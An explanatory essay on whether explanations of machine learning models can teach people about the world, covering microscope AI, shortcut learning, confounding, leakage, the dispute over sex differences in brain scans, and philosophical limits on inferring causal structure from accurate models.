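# Whether explanations of AI models can teach people about the world

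## The claim and the steps from data to human knowledge

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a computer has set by working through examples. Training on enough X-rays labeled with diagnoses, or enough records of past weather, produces a function that predicts the diagnosis or tomorrow's rain, in some fields better than the methods experts had built from what they knew. The function can only do this by using regularities in the examples, and some of these may be ones that no one has noticed. Its builders usually cannot list the regularities, because they arise from the combined effect of thousands or billions of parameters, few of which mean anything alone.

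Interpretability research, also known as explainable AI, looks for ways to explain a trained model, which means describing to people what it relies on or computes. Most people who want an explanation want it to help them decide whether to deploy, repair or trust the model. A more ambitious claim is that a model may hold knowledge that people lack, and that studying an explanation of the model can teach them this knowledge, such as something new about tumours, proteins or chess. "Knowledge" is used loosely here and need only mean a regularity that the model's outputs depend on and that a person could in principle learn to use.

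### Where the claim comes from

The interpretability researcher Chris Olah made an early version of the claim in *Visualizing Representations* (2015), which compared a trained network to a telescope. One can study a telescope by watching how it magnifies the night sky, but the stars are the better subject. Olah thought that pictures of a network's inner workings likewise teach people at least as much about the data as about the network. His example was a set of word vectors, lists of numbers that stand for words, which other researchers had computed from Wikipedia. Subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives a direction, and the words farthest along it include terms from the military, management and sport. Olah read this as a reflection of culture in language, but the same list could support different claims about English, the people who write Wikipedia, or society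 at large.

Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, proposed interfaces that would let people work directly with the representations inside models, as "new tools for reasoning". Hubinger (2019) brought the name "microscope AI" to a wider public in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, which is Hubinger's own interpretation of Olah's views. The motive there was safety, since an AI agent that acts in the world may act badly. A microscope AI would only predict, and people would look inside it, learn what it had learned, and act on it themselves. In Hubinger's example, a microscope version of Google Translate would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge that the translation model has implicitly picked up, rather than a tool that produces translations.

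According to the post, Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with agents and had more hope for other uses of interpretability. Whether microscopes can compete has little bearing on whether they can teach people, but a conjecture in the same post has more. Olah expected the concepts inside models to become crisper and easier to read as models approach human performance, then to stay crisp but become "alien" as models surpass it. If he is right, explanations get harder to follow in the models people could learn the most from. The conjecture rested on his experience with image networks and a sketched curve, so it is only a reason for caution.

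Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, supplied the picture people now use most often for this gap. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), which Kim co-wrote, describes it with two overlapping sets. M is roughly what a machine knows, and H is what humans know. The overlap M ∩ H holds what both know, H − M what only humans know, and M − H what only the machine knows. The paper criticizes most interpretability work for trying to fit M into the overlap, because researchers who search a model for concepts they already have names for could never find one that has no name.

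They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and free of irrelevant detail. For example, someone who knows what a beak is can use that knowledge to recognise birds. They therefore test a concept by teaching it to another person or program and checking whether it helps. They applied this test to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess.

Superhuman performance does not show that M − H contains anything worth teaching. Schut and colleagues note that such performance can come from sheer computing power as well as from new ways of reasoning or from knowledge that people lack, and people can't learn new reasoning or knowledge from a program that wins only because it examines far more positions. A more serious problem is that the two sets do not separate truths from errors. A model trained on flawed data will depend on regularities that people "lack" because those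 regularities do not exist outside the data. If M − H means everything that the model uses and people do not, it includes both discoveries and artefacts. This problem is easy to miss in chess, because the rules settle which moves win. Schut and colleagues chose the game partly because checking the truth is much easier there than in science or medicine.

*Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* (Mengaldo, 2024) turns the idea into a procedure for the sciences. Scientists start with a model that predicts at least as well as the methods built on human knowledge, and use an interpretability method to find which data the model relied on. They then compare this "machine view" with the "human view", the existing body of knowledge. Agreement between the two lends some support to the model, while disagreement gives scientists something to investigate. The method shows only which data the model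 used. People still have to work out why those data should matter, and how the model combined them often remains unknown, so Mengaldo calls the machine view a "glimpse" of what the model has learned.

Mengaldo asks that a machine view be accurate, reproducible and understandable to scientists. By "accurate" he means that it describes the model correctly, which is better called faithfulness. Scientists could still learn something false from a machine view that meets all three criteria. Whether the lesson is true depends on his prior assumption that the model has learned something real, and causal, about the phenomenon. He is open about this and warns that spurious patterns could lead scientists to pursue wrong answers, but an assumption this important needs evidence of its own.

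Some philosophers doubt that the procedure could yield anything very new. Champion, in *Strong Novelty Regained*, answers two versions of this doubt. Ratti argues that biologists must use existing concepts to label the training examples and interpret the output, so a model can extend biological theory but cannot change its basic concepts. Boge allows that deep learning might prompt such a change, but only if people have the background ideas to make sense of the model's results. Champion replies that people can label something without understanding it. Seismologists, for example, can label the places where aftershocks struck without knowing how aftershocks relate to the main shock, which is the interesting question. She also argues that a finding can be important without introducing a new concept, for example by surprising people or drawing their attention to something useful that they had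 overlooked.

Champion seems to be right that novelty is possible. The claim does not need wholly new concepts, because M − H might consist largely of unfamiliar connections between familiar ones, as Schut and colleagues also allow. But Boge's point that somebody has to be in a position to understand the explanation still holds.

### From phenomenon to person

The claim compresses several steps into one, and it helps to pull them apart:

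phenomenon → data → model → explanation → lesson → person

Suppose researchers want to know how Alzheimer's disease shows up in the blood. The phenomenon is the disease and its effects on blood in the population they care about. *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) defines a phenomenon as a real-world process whose interesting aspects can be described by random variables, and the data as observations drawn from it. Here the data are measurements of blood samples from certain patients at certain clinics, with a diagnosis for each patient. The model is a function that predicts the diagnosis from the measurements. The explanation might be a ranking of the measurements by how much they influence the prediction. A researcher draws a lesson from the ranking, which is a claim about the phenomenon, such as that people with the disease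 tend to have less of some protein. The last step, human knowledge, is complete when a person understands the claim, has good reason to believe it, and can use it without the model.

Any step can go wrong, and doing a later step well does not fix an earlier error. If the clinics stored patients' tubes for longer than those of healthy volunteers, and the protein decays in storage, the model may predict very well on tubes from those clinics and the explanation may describe the model perfectly. The lesson about Alzheimer's disease will still be false, because the difference in protein comes from how long the tubes were stored.

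A lesson is valid if it is true of the phenomenon it claims to describe. For that, the measurements must measure what their names suggest, the diagnoses must be right, and the pattern must not be an artifact of how people entered the sample. The model must also depend on the pattern in the phenomenon rather than on a stand-in for it. Validity also depends on how the lesson is worded. Freiesleben and colleagues hold that, without further assumptions, inferences of this kind reveal only associations. Low protein might go with the disease because it contributes to it, because it results from it, or because patients take a drug that lowers protein. The claim that low protein is associated with the disease can therefore be valid even if the claim that it causes the disease is not.

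Generalisability is whether a lesson that is true of the cases it came from also holds for different ones, such as patients at other clinics, in other age groups or at other stages of disease. The original data or a fresh sample must cover enough of that variety, and the model must keep relying on the same thing when the setting changes.

A lesson is reliable if it stays the same when the sample, the training run or the explanation method changes. Small samples and training itself can both make a lesson unreliable. A different few hundred patients might have pointed to a different protein. Olah observed that every training run gives new representations, even for the same network, although some of the differences, such as two neurons having swapped places, don't matter. Reliability is useful, but a reliable lesson can still be false. In the storage-times example, every new sample from those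 clinics and every new training run could return the same false lesson.

Predictive accuracy, the match between the model's outputs and observed outcomes, is evidence that the model has found some regularity. It does not establish which regularity the model has found, or whether that regularity belongs to the phenomenon or only to the data.

### Kinds of explanation

A neural network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. Some explanation methods only relate the output to the input, while others try to interpret the activations.

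Attribution gives each part of the input, or each internal feature, a score for how much it contributed to an output. Researchers can compute the score by removing or scrambling a part and measuring how much the output changes, or by calculating how steeply the output changes with a small change in that part. For an image, colouring each pixel by its score produces a saliency map. The map shows which regions the model was sensitive to, but not what in those regions mattered. A bright patch on a lung X-ray could be due to a shadow's shape, its texture, or a cable lying across the chest. Mengaldo also cautions that such after-the-fact methods can be unreliable and that their results are not unique.

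A counterfactual example is a copy of an input, altered so that the model treats it differently, such as a slightly changed face that the model now puts in another age group. People compare the two versions and try to name the difference. This can reveal what changed as well as where, provided the alteration is realistic and did not change several things at once.

A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations, such as whether a bird in the picture has a visible beak. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about beaks, but the model may not use it. Training a probe also requires examples that people have already labelled, so probes can only detect concepts already in H.

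A concept vector is a direction in the space of activations that researchers take to represent a concept. Olah's direction from "woman" to "man" is a simple example. If **h** is the list of activations for an input and **v** is the concept vector, the product **h** · **v** measures how strongly the concept is present. Researchers can derive **v** from examples with and without a known concept, or search for directions that nobody has named yet. Both methods assume that the network represents concepts as directions. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption but say that a surprising amount of evidence supports it. They accept that it may cause them to miss some concepts.

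A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Freiesleben and colleagues show one unit of an image network that responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate such mixtures. It rewrites the first network's activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original activations from that list. Training it to use few entries at a time encourages each entry, or feature, to represent one thing. The method needs no labels beforehand, which makes it attractive for exploring M − H, but a person still has to look at the inputs that activate a feature and guess what it represents.

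Finally, one can choose a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from Portuguese schools:

predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

The formula predicts a mathematics grade of 10.46 for a student with an average grade in Portuguese, and 0.77 points more for each additional point in Portuguese. The formula is both the model and the explanation, so the explanation cannot misrepresent the model, but it may still describe the students badly. Simple models can perform worse than complex ones on complex tasks, although researchers dispute how often they do.

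### Auditing a model and learning from it

People use all these methods for two easily confused purposes, which Freiesleben and colleagues call model audit and scientific inference. An auditor is sceptical of the model and checks it against something, such as known answers or a legal standard. A scientist who hopes to learn from the model has no known answers for the part she wants to learn, so she has to trust the model to some extent. Suppose an attribution method reveals that the blood-test model depends on how long each tube stood in storage. The audit has succeeded, but the scientist has learned nothing about Alzheimer's disease, only that she should not use this model to study it.

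Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that several rounds of auditing must come before any inference about the world. This is sensible, but an audit compares the model with what people already know, which by definition excludes everything in M − H. An auditor who rejects every departure from existing knowledge will therefore reject discoveries along with artefacts, while a lenient one will keep both. According to Champion, Ratti makes much the same point about biology, where researchers judge unexpected outputs by existing theory and so seldom let them overturn it. The explanation cannot show which departures are discoveries, because a faithful explanation looks the same whether the model is right or wrong about the world.

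So a lesson from an explanation begins as a hypothesis. It becomes an established finding only through evidence that does not depend on the same model and data, such as an independent sample, a different way of measuring the protein, or an experiment that changes the suspected cause. In the Lamarr Institute's *Insights from the AAAI XAI4Sci Explainable Machine Learning for Sciences Workshop*, Katharina Beckh similarly writes that explanations in science need to be verifiable so that researchers can generate new hypotheses from them, and that their appeal matters less.

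We can tolerate more errors in a source of hypotheses when the hypotheses are easier to test. Both speakers on medicine at that workshop argued against after-the-fact explanations. A speaker from materials science, where simulations are fairly easy to run, used such explanations to find better designs for optical devices, but the explanations did not show why the designs worked.

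## How faults in the data become false lessons

Training favours any pattern that predicts the recorded outcome in the examples, whether the pattern comes from the disease or from the way one hospital labels its X-rays. A correct explanation of a model can therefore give readers a false belief about the disease.

### Shortcuts

Suppose two hospitals each give 1,000 chest X-rays to a research project. Hospital A takes the region's serious cases, and 800 of its scans are positive. At hospital B only 100 are. Each hospital prints its own small marker in the corner of the image. A model that reads nothing but the marker, and calls every scan from A positive and every scan from B negative, does as follows:

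| | Positive scans | Model's answer | Correct answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 800 of 1,000 | always positive | 800 | 0.5 |
| Hospital B | 100 of 1,000 | always negative | 900 | 0.5 |
| Both together | 900 of 2,000 | depends on marker | 1,700 (85%) | about 0.85 |

AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Within each hospital, the model gives every scan the same score, so it can't rank sick patients above healthy ones, and its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. You can't see this from accuracy, even calculated separately for each hospital. The model is right on 80% of scans at A and 90% at B only because most of A's patients are ill and most of B's are not.

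Keeping some scans out of training and testing on them does not reveal the problem either. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what such a test can establish. For a model f and n test cases with inputs xᵢ and true outcomes yᵢ, the test measures the average error

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ scores how far each prediction is from the truth. This estimates the expected error on new cases, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], if the test cases are independent of the model, if they are independent draws from one and the same distribution, and if there are enough of them. A few hundred scans picked at random from the two hospitals before training meet these conditions well enough, and they will correctly show an accuracy of about 85%. That is how often the model would be right on more scans from the same mixture of hospitals. To conclude that it has learned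 what the disease looks like, one needs further assumptions, and Freiesleben and Zezulka ask researchers to state these and give evidence for each.

If the model relies on the printed marker, a saliency map will highlight the corner of the image and the fault will be easy to see. However, the exposure, the sharpness and the way patients stand can also reveal which hospital took the image. A model that relies on these might produce a map that highlights the lungs. A radiologist could then spend months studying a faint texture in the lower lungs that is really produced by hospital A's machine, even though the map correctly showed what the model was using.

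Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt detectors of this kind. The AUROC was about 0.99 on unseen images from the same sources, but fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from other hospitals. Saliency maps often highlighted the edges of the picture and the letters that radiographers use to mark left and right. The researchers also trained a second network to make negative images look positive, and it changed the same letters and edges. The detectors still did better than chance on images from other hospitals, so they may have learned something about the disease, though some shortcuts could also carry over between hospitals.

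### Confounding and the effect of treatment

Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both the input and the outcome. Age, for example, makes a broken hip more likely and also changes how the bones look on an X-ray. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley and colleagues (2019) measured how much such factors contributed to one network's success. The network's AUROC was 0.78 on ordinary test images. It dropped to 0.67 when the researchers chose test cases so that patients with and without fractures were alike in characteristics such as age. When they also balanced hospital procedures, such as which scanner was used, it dropped to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Almost all of the network's apparent ability to detect fractures therefore came from differences in who the patients were and how the hospital had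 handled them.

The best-known false lesson in this field came from the effects of treatment. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one that learned readable rules found that asthma lowers the risk. Doctors knew this was because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. A neural network made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same rule and others like it that no one could see.

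Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to these data, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 features. Their model adds up one curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect every part. It reached an AUROC of about 0.86, slightly above the 0.85 of a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees and is much harder to read. Doctors could easily see the asthma effect and similar effects for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and could remove or correct these terms.

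Intensive care came after the asthma and was part of how asthma led to fewer deaths, so this is not strictly confounding, though people often call it that. Among patients treated as these were, those with asthma did die less often. Shortening that to "asthma protects against pneumonia" makes it false, and dangerous if asthmatic patients are sent home as a result. People caught the error because they already knew about asthma. If the same curve had described an unfamiliar protein, they would have had much less reason to doubt it.

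### Selection and badly measured outcomes

The way people are selected for a dataset can create patterns that don't exist in the wider population. Suppose that in a population of 10,000, 10% have disease X and 10% have disease Y, and the chance of having X is the same with or without Y. Then 100 people have both diseases, 900 have only X, 900 have only Y, and 8,100 have neither. A clinic sees only the 1,900 people who have at least one of the diseases. All of its patients without Y have X, but only 100 of the 1,000 patients with Y do. A model trained on the clinic's records will learn that Y is a strong sign that X is absent. An attribution method will rank Y as the most important input, and a reader may wrongly conclude that Y protects against X.

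The outcome a model predicts can also be a poor measure of what it is meant to represent. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a program that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. It predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Someone using an explanation of the program to learn what makes people ill would have learned partly about access to doctors. Adjusting the inputs doesn't fix this, because the error is in the choice of outcome to predict.

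A dataset may have both faults. Fairer Disputations' *Trust the AI Scientist?* describes several studies that claimed to recognise criminals from their faces. The networks had learned artefacts of the images, such as the colour of mugshots, because the photographs of criminals differed from the others in ways unrelated to anatomy. Even with matched photographs, a criminal record would show whom the police arrest and the courts convict rather than who commits crimes.

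### Leakage

Leakage means that information from the test data, or information that would not be available when the model is in use, gets into training. Unlike a shortcut, it makes the test score itself wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, surveyed reports of leakage across the sciences and found 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Some researchers had no separate test set. Others had put the same patient in both training and test data, or used an input that gives the answer away, such as a prescription for blood-pressure drugs in a model meant to predict high blood pressure. Kapoor and Narayanan also reworked studies that predict civil wars, in which complex models had appeared to do much better than logistic regression, a simple, decades-old method. Correcting the leakage removed most of that advantage.

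Choosing a model's inputs before setting aside test data is an easy mistake, and it has an especially bad effect on explanations. A study might have 100 patients and 10,000 blood protein measurements, none of them related to the disease. By luck, the strongest will have a correlation of about 0.4 with the diagnosis. If a researcher picks the best 20 measurements using all 100 patients, and only then sets 20 patients aside for testing, those patients have already helped to choose the measurements. The model will therefore predict their diagnoses well. A few proteins will then appear in the explanation, and the good test score will make them look like a discovery.

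Freiesleben and Zezulka qualify the rule that test data must stay apart from the model. Researchers who check many versions of a model against one test set make the two dependent, but this does not always ruin the estimate of the model's performance. It can make the margin of error much wider, so they need more test cases to reach the same conclusion. The harm from leakage therefore varies in degree, and a reader can seldom judge it from the explanation.

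### Whether explanations reveal the fault

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) made attribution maps for an image classifier and found that it often recognised horses by a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag. When the team pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse. Nobody had added the tag as a test, and many researchers had used those pictures for years.

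A more famous case is weaker evidence, because almost half of the people tested had thought of the answer before they saw any explanations. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. They asked 27 students with some training in machine learning what the classifier might be using. The explanations clearly helped, since 12 students mentioned the snow before seeing them and 25 did afterwards.

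Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined what happens when users don't already suspect a shortcut. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a shortcut (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They then added the shortcut to clean images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as relying on the shortcut if this changed its prediction to the class trained with the shortcut more than 85% of the time. They counted a model as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut.

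When the researchers knew about the tag and used images that contained it, the attribution maps highlighted it. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that showed only the tag, on a scale where identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. For the hand X-rays, the four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. But maps of normal models, which didn't use the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same ideal. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model depends on it. None of the attribution methods worked reliably for the blurred background.

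A user who doesn't know about the shortcut may look only at images without it. To test this case, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of shortcut models and normal models on clean images, and concluded that the maps would not alert anyone. Their numbers are less clear. On the hand X-rays, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is only weak similarity by their own rule of thumb, so the maps of the two models did differ. But this difference is of little use in practice, because an engineer with a faulty model has no normal one to compare it with, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

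*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) criticises these measures as hard to interpret and proposes one based on information. It finds that explanations often contain much information about whether a model relies on a shortcut, but often in a form that people don't notice. This fits the numbers just given. Better tools might bring the information out, but someone looking at the maps by eye will often miss it.

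Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With no explanation, the median rating of the faulty models was 4. Explanations lowered the median to 3, the middle of the scale, among participants who had no warning about shortcuts. Among participants who were warned, only those using one method rejected the models, with a median of 2. That method scores how much a model depends on a concept the user has named in advance.

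All of these experiments used images, and the results might be better with other methods or kinds of data. Explanations exposed the horse tag and the snow because both were visible, appeared in the pictures that people inspected, and, once highlighted, were obviously irrelevant to being a horse or a wolf. Explanations work much less well for a cue that is spread out, invisible or missing from the inspected cases. They probably also work less well for a false cue that looks plausible, as a real discovery would.

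### The dispute over sex differences in brain scans

A recent argument in neuroscience involves several of these faults at once. Ryali and colleagues at Stanford (2024) trained a neural network to tell women from men using functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain as a stand-in for neural activity. The participants had no task in the scanner. According to *AI uncovers significant differences between male and female brains, study reveals* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024), the network was right for 90 to 91% of people in the Human Connectome Project, a large American collection of scans. The team then used an attribution method to find the brain regions that contributed most to its classifications.

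The regions belonged mainly to the default mode network, which is active when people think about themselves, and to the striatum and the limbic network, which are involved in learning and reward. GEN's *AI finds women and men differ with respect to brain organization* reports that the team also built models to predict how well people did on certain cognitive tests. One model worked only for men and another only for women. Vinod Menon, the senior author, called the findings very strong evidence that sex is "a robust determinant of human brain organization".

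Lockhart, Fuentes and colleagues (2025), in *Not so binary or generalizable*, object to almost every step, starting with the accuracy. They write that the network misclassified 18% of people from outside the original sample, which is no better than the average for such studies over the previous 12 years. The 90% figure is compatible with this because it comes from within the Human Connectome Project, but it is easily applied more widely. *Deep learning inductive biases for fMRI time series classification during resting-state* (2025), for example, says that what appears to be the same network keeps an accuracy of around 90% across independent studies.

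The second objection concerns a plot in which women and men form two completely separate groups. Lockhart and colleagues say that the team first selected the measures that differed most between the sexes in the sample, then plotted the same people using only those measures. They argue that with millions of parameters and about 1,500 people, one can always get such a separation. They are right about the plot. Similarly, if researchers pick the 20 blood measurements that differ most between the sick and healthy people in a sample, those measurements can seem to separate the two groups even if they are meaningless. But the objection does not undermine the classifier, because overfitting to one group of people cannot explain why a network is right for 82% of a different group.

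Brain size might explain the network's success. Men's brains are about a tenth larger on average, and size affects how regions connect. Lockhart and colleagues cite work on data from the same project in which size accounted for much of a classifier's success, even when the inputs were measures of brain function, and they complain that the Stanford team never examined this. Fairer Disputations adds head movement and bodily rhythms as possible cues. An attribution map can't show whether the network used such cues, because it divides the credit among brain regions and would highlight regions even if the network were picking up movement.

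Menon's team replied in the same journal. Stanford Medicine's *Publications* lists the reply as *Advancing the understanding of sex differences in functional brain organization with innovative AI tools*, which suggests the team still regards the work as an advance. Their main evidence is that the network also worked on scans from several sites in the United States and Europe without further training, and GEN reports that this controls for many confounders. It rules out anything peculiar to one scanner or hospital, but not brain size or movement, since these may differ between women and men at every site.

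Studies that deal with brain size directly suggest that women's and men's brains also differ in other ways. *Accurate sex prediction of cisgender and transgender individuals without brain size bias* tested two remedies, removing from each feature the part that brain size predicts and training on women and men matched for size, and reports high accuracy with models free of size bias. That study used brain structure, however, rather than activity. In *Robust but independent sex differences in human brain function, structure, and behavior*, Liu, Mahony and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 978 people during seven tasks. They found small to moderate sex differences across 85% of the cortex, which did not match the differences in volume. These results make it more believable that there was something besides size for the Stanford network to find, though neither shows what it relied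 on.

The regions also have some support from other studies. Luo, Hettwer and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable sex differences in functional brain organization follow the cortical hierarchy*, analysed four datasets with 3,355 people aged 5 to 23. Connections within networks were stronger in females, most clearly in the default mode network. *Reproducible sex differences in personalised functional network topography in youth*, with 6,437 participants, found that the layout of the default mode network across the cortex also showed some of the largest sex differences. Neither study depended on the Stanford network or its explanation, so they are better evidence about the brain than a second attribution map would be.

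One objection from Lockhart and colleagues would apply far beyond this case. They write that a phenomenon either needs a deep network with millions of parameters or has a form that people can learn from, "but not both". This is too strong, because a complicated model can depend on something simple. The COVID-19 detectors had millions of parameters, and part of what they had learned was that certain letters in the corner of a scan mean it is positive. The objection holds for the kind of explanation the Stanford team gave, because a list of brain regions leaves out what the network computed from them. Lockhart and colleagues also point out that these regions take part in so many mental functions that a neuroscientist learns very little from their names.

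Women and men now seem fairly likely to differ on average in the activity of the default mode network. This does not mean that they have two distinct kinds of brain, since a classifier can reach 82% accuracy by combining many small differences between groups that overlap on every measure. Fairer Disputations quotes a headline from the Institute for Family Studies that went further, claiming the research "confirms that gender differences are hardwired". But the youngest participants were 20 and had lived all their lives as women or men, and GEN notes that the study does not address whether the differences come from early development, hormones or social circumstances.

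## What an accurate model can tell us about the phenomenon

Suppose the Stanford team could show that its network doesn't use brain size or head movement, that it works at every hospital, and that the attribution map describes it faithfully. Menon concluded that sex is a determinant of how the brain is organised, which is a causal claim. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that no causal claim would follow even if the team showed all of this. They list the Stanford study among many that use explanations to learn about the world.

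### Two checks and what they miss

Their argument starts from a chain with two links. Let f be the true function that connects inputs to outcomes in the world, h* the trained model, and g* an explanation that some method E computes from the model:

f ← h* ← g*, where g* = E(h*)

An explanation approximates a model, and the model approximates the world. Researchers check the model by comparing its outputs with observed outcomes, which gives its predictive accuracy (Oh and Jin call this reliability). They check the explanation by comparing it with the model, which gives its faithfulness. A scientist usually also wants to know the phenomenon's causal, mechanistic or counterfactual structure, meaning what brings about what, by which steps, and what would have happened otherwise. Neither check tests for that structure, since accuracy depends only on outcomes and faithfulness only on the model.

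Oh and Jin argue that an accurate model copies a phenomenon's outcomes but need not copy how they come about, so even a perfect description of the model may not explain the phenomenon. They support this with three cases.

The COVID-19 detectors studied by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee are the easiest case. Saliency maps highlighted the letters that mark left and right on the images, and the detectors did rely on them. Swapping those letters between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The maps did not distinguish the letters from real signs of disease, but testing the detectors on images from other hospitals exposed the problem.

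Now suppose that radiographers everywhere position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A model that detects the disease and a model that detects the position would then make the same predictions and get the same score on every test. Testing them at another hospital wouldn't help, because the same pattern would hold there. A single sick patient positioned like a healthy one would be enough to tell the models apart. To get such a case, researchers could edit an image to add the disease without changing the position, or look for a ward that images everyone in the same position. Either way, they would need to know something about the disease or the ward that they did not learn from the model.

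The last case involves two hypothetical models that use no shortcuts and give the right output for every input. One follows the same steps as nature and the other follows different steps, much as one person works out 6 × 4 by adding four sixes and another remembers the answer. Each model can have a perfectly faithful explanation, but only the first model's explanation also describes nature. If a scientist happens to have the first model and takes its explanation to describe nature, she is right. But she would have had equally good grounds for believing the other model's explanation, so Oh and Jin conclude that she was lucky and does not have knowledge.

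This last case shows less than they conclude from it, because they count counterfactual relations as part of the structure. Suppose a model gives the right crop yield for every combination of water and fertiliser, including combinations that only an experimenter would try. We could use it to find out what extra water would do, even if nothing inside the model resembles a plant, but not how the plant uses the water. So perfect accuracy would reveal some of the structure if it extended to inputs that someone had deliberately changed. Researchers can rarely test a model on such inputs, and a model that is accurate only for cases that happen to occur may be no better than the one that detects the patient's position.

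Researchers could try to build the right structure into the model beforehand, for example by making it estimate the size of a tumour and then predict survival from that estimate alone. A faithful explanation would then mention tumour size, perhaps correctly. Oh and Jin reply that the researchers put this structure in themselves, so they did not learn it from the model. The constraint also covers only the steps it names, so training still determines how the model estimates size from the image, and the same gap reappears there. This seems right, although people could still learn whatever the researchers left open, such as how steeply survival falls as tumours grow.

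### How-possibly and how-actually

Philosophers distinguish a how-actually explanation, which describes what really produces a phenomenon, from a how-possibly explanation, which describes something that could produce it. Oh and Jin argue only that an accurate model and a faithful explanation of it are not enough to establish a how-actually explanation. They accept that the explanation of a model can suggest a how-possibly one.

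Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* illustrates the distinction with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which long predates deep learning. Schelling wanted to know whether people's preferences alone could segregate a city. He put two types of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. A coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type, and this continues until no coin moves. The board ends up segregated, even though each coin would stay put if only 30% of its neighbours were of its own type. Mild preferences could therefore segregate a city without institutional racism. The model cannot show whether they have done so in any real city, and researchers found some limited evidence of this only many years later.

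Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is used to explain. She thinks this is the main obstacle to understanding the world with a model, and that the model's opacity matters much less. People can learn about segregation from Schelling's model without knowing which programming language a computer version uses, and a climate scientist need not know how her program computes factorials. Likewise, a deep network could help explain a phenomenon even if nobody can follow its calculations, as long as good evidence links it to that phenomenon.

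This is hardly an objection to Oh and Jin, who also say that the scientist must bring evidence from elsewhere. The dispute is over whether people must understand the model as well. Räz and Beisbart, as Boge and Mosig (2025) report in *Put it to the Test*, accept Sullivan's claim only for a weak sort of understanding, a general grasp of a subject. They argue that understanding why something happens takes more, and that researchers do not fully know which features a network picks up or how it combines them. The comparison with factorials does seem weak here. A scientist can know that her program computes factorials without knowing how, but nobody can say so briefly what a large network computes.

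Boge and Mosig bring up AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. A great deal of good evidence links its predictions to real proteins, but the predictions don't explain why proteins fold as they do. Boge and Mosig conclude that a strong link is not enough. Sullivan could reply that the evidence links AlphaFold2 to finished structures and hardly at all to the process of folding, so link uncertainty is still high for the question of why proteins fold as they do. Either way, the evidence has to match the question, and accurate predictions of a protein's shape don't establish how it folds.

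They also think that Räz and Beisbart ask for too much. Scientists can find out what a network has learned without finding out how it works. In particle physics, for example, researchers trained networks to separate interesting collisions from background. Adding inputs calculated from physical laws hardly improved the networks, but their performance collapsed when the researchers statistically removed the same information from the data. The networks had evidently learned these quantities without being given them, although neither experiment revealed how.

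The physicists already knew which quantities to look for. When the regularity is unknown, Boge and Mosig want researchers to turn the explanation into a hypothesis and test a prediction that rival hypotheses do not make. They compare this to the history of scurvy. Lemons worked as a remedy, and the British navy gave them to all its sailors from 1797, but for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed and no one knew why. If any citrus juice cured scurvy, boiled lemon juice and West Indian limes should have worked too, but they often didn't. These failures of a rule that usually predicted well pointed to a particular substance that only fresh lemons contained in sufficient amounts, later identified as vitamin C.

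### Trusting a model without following it

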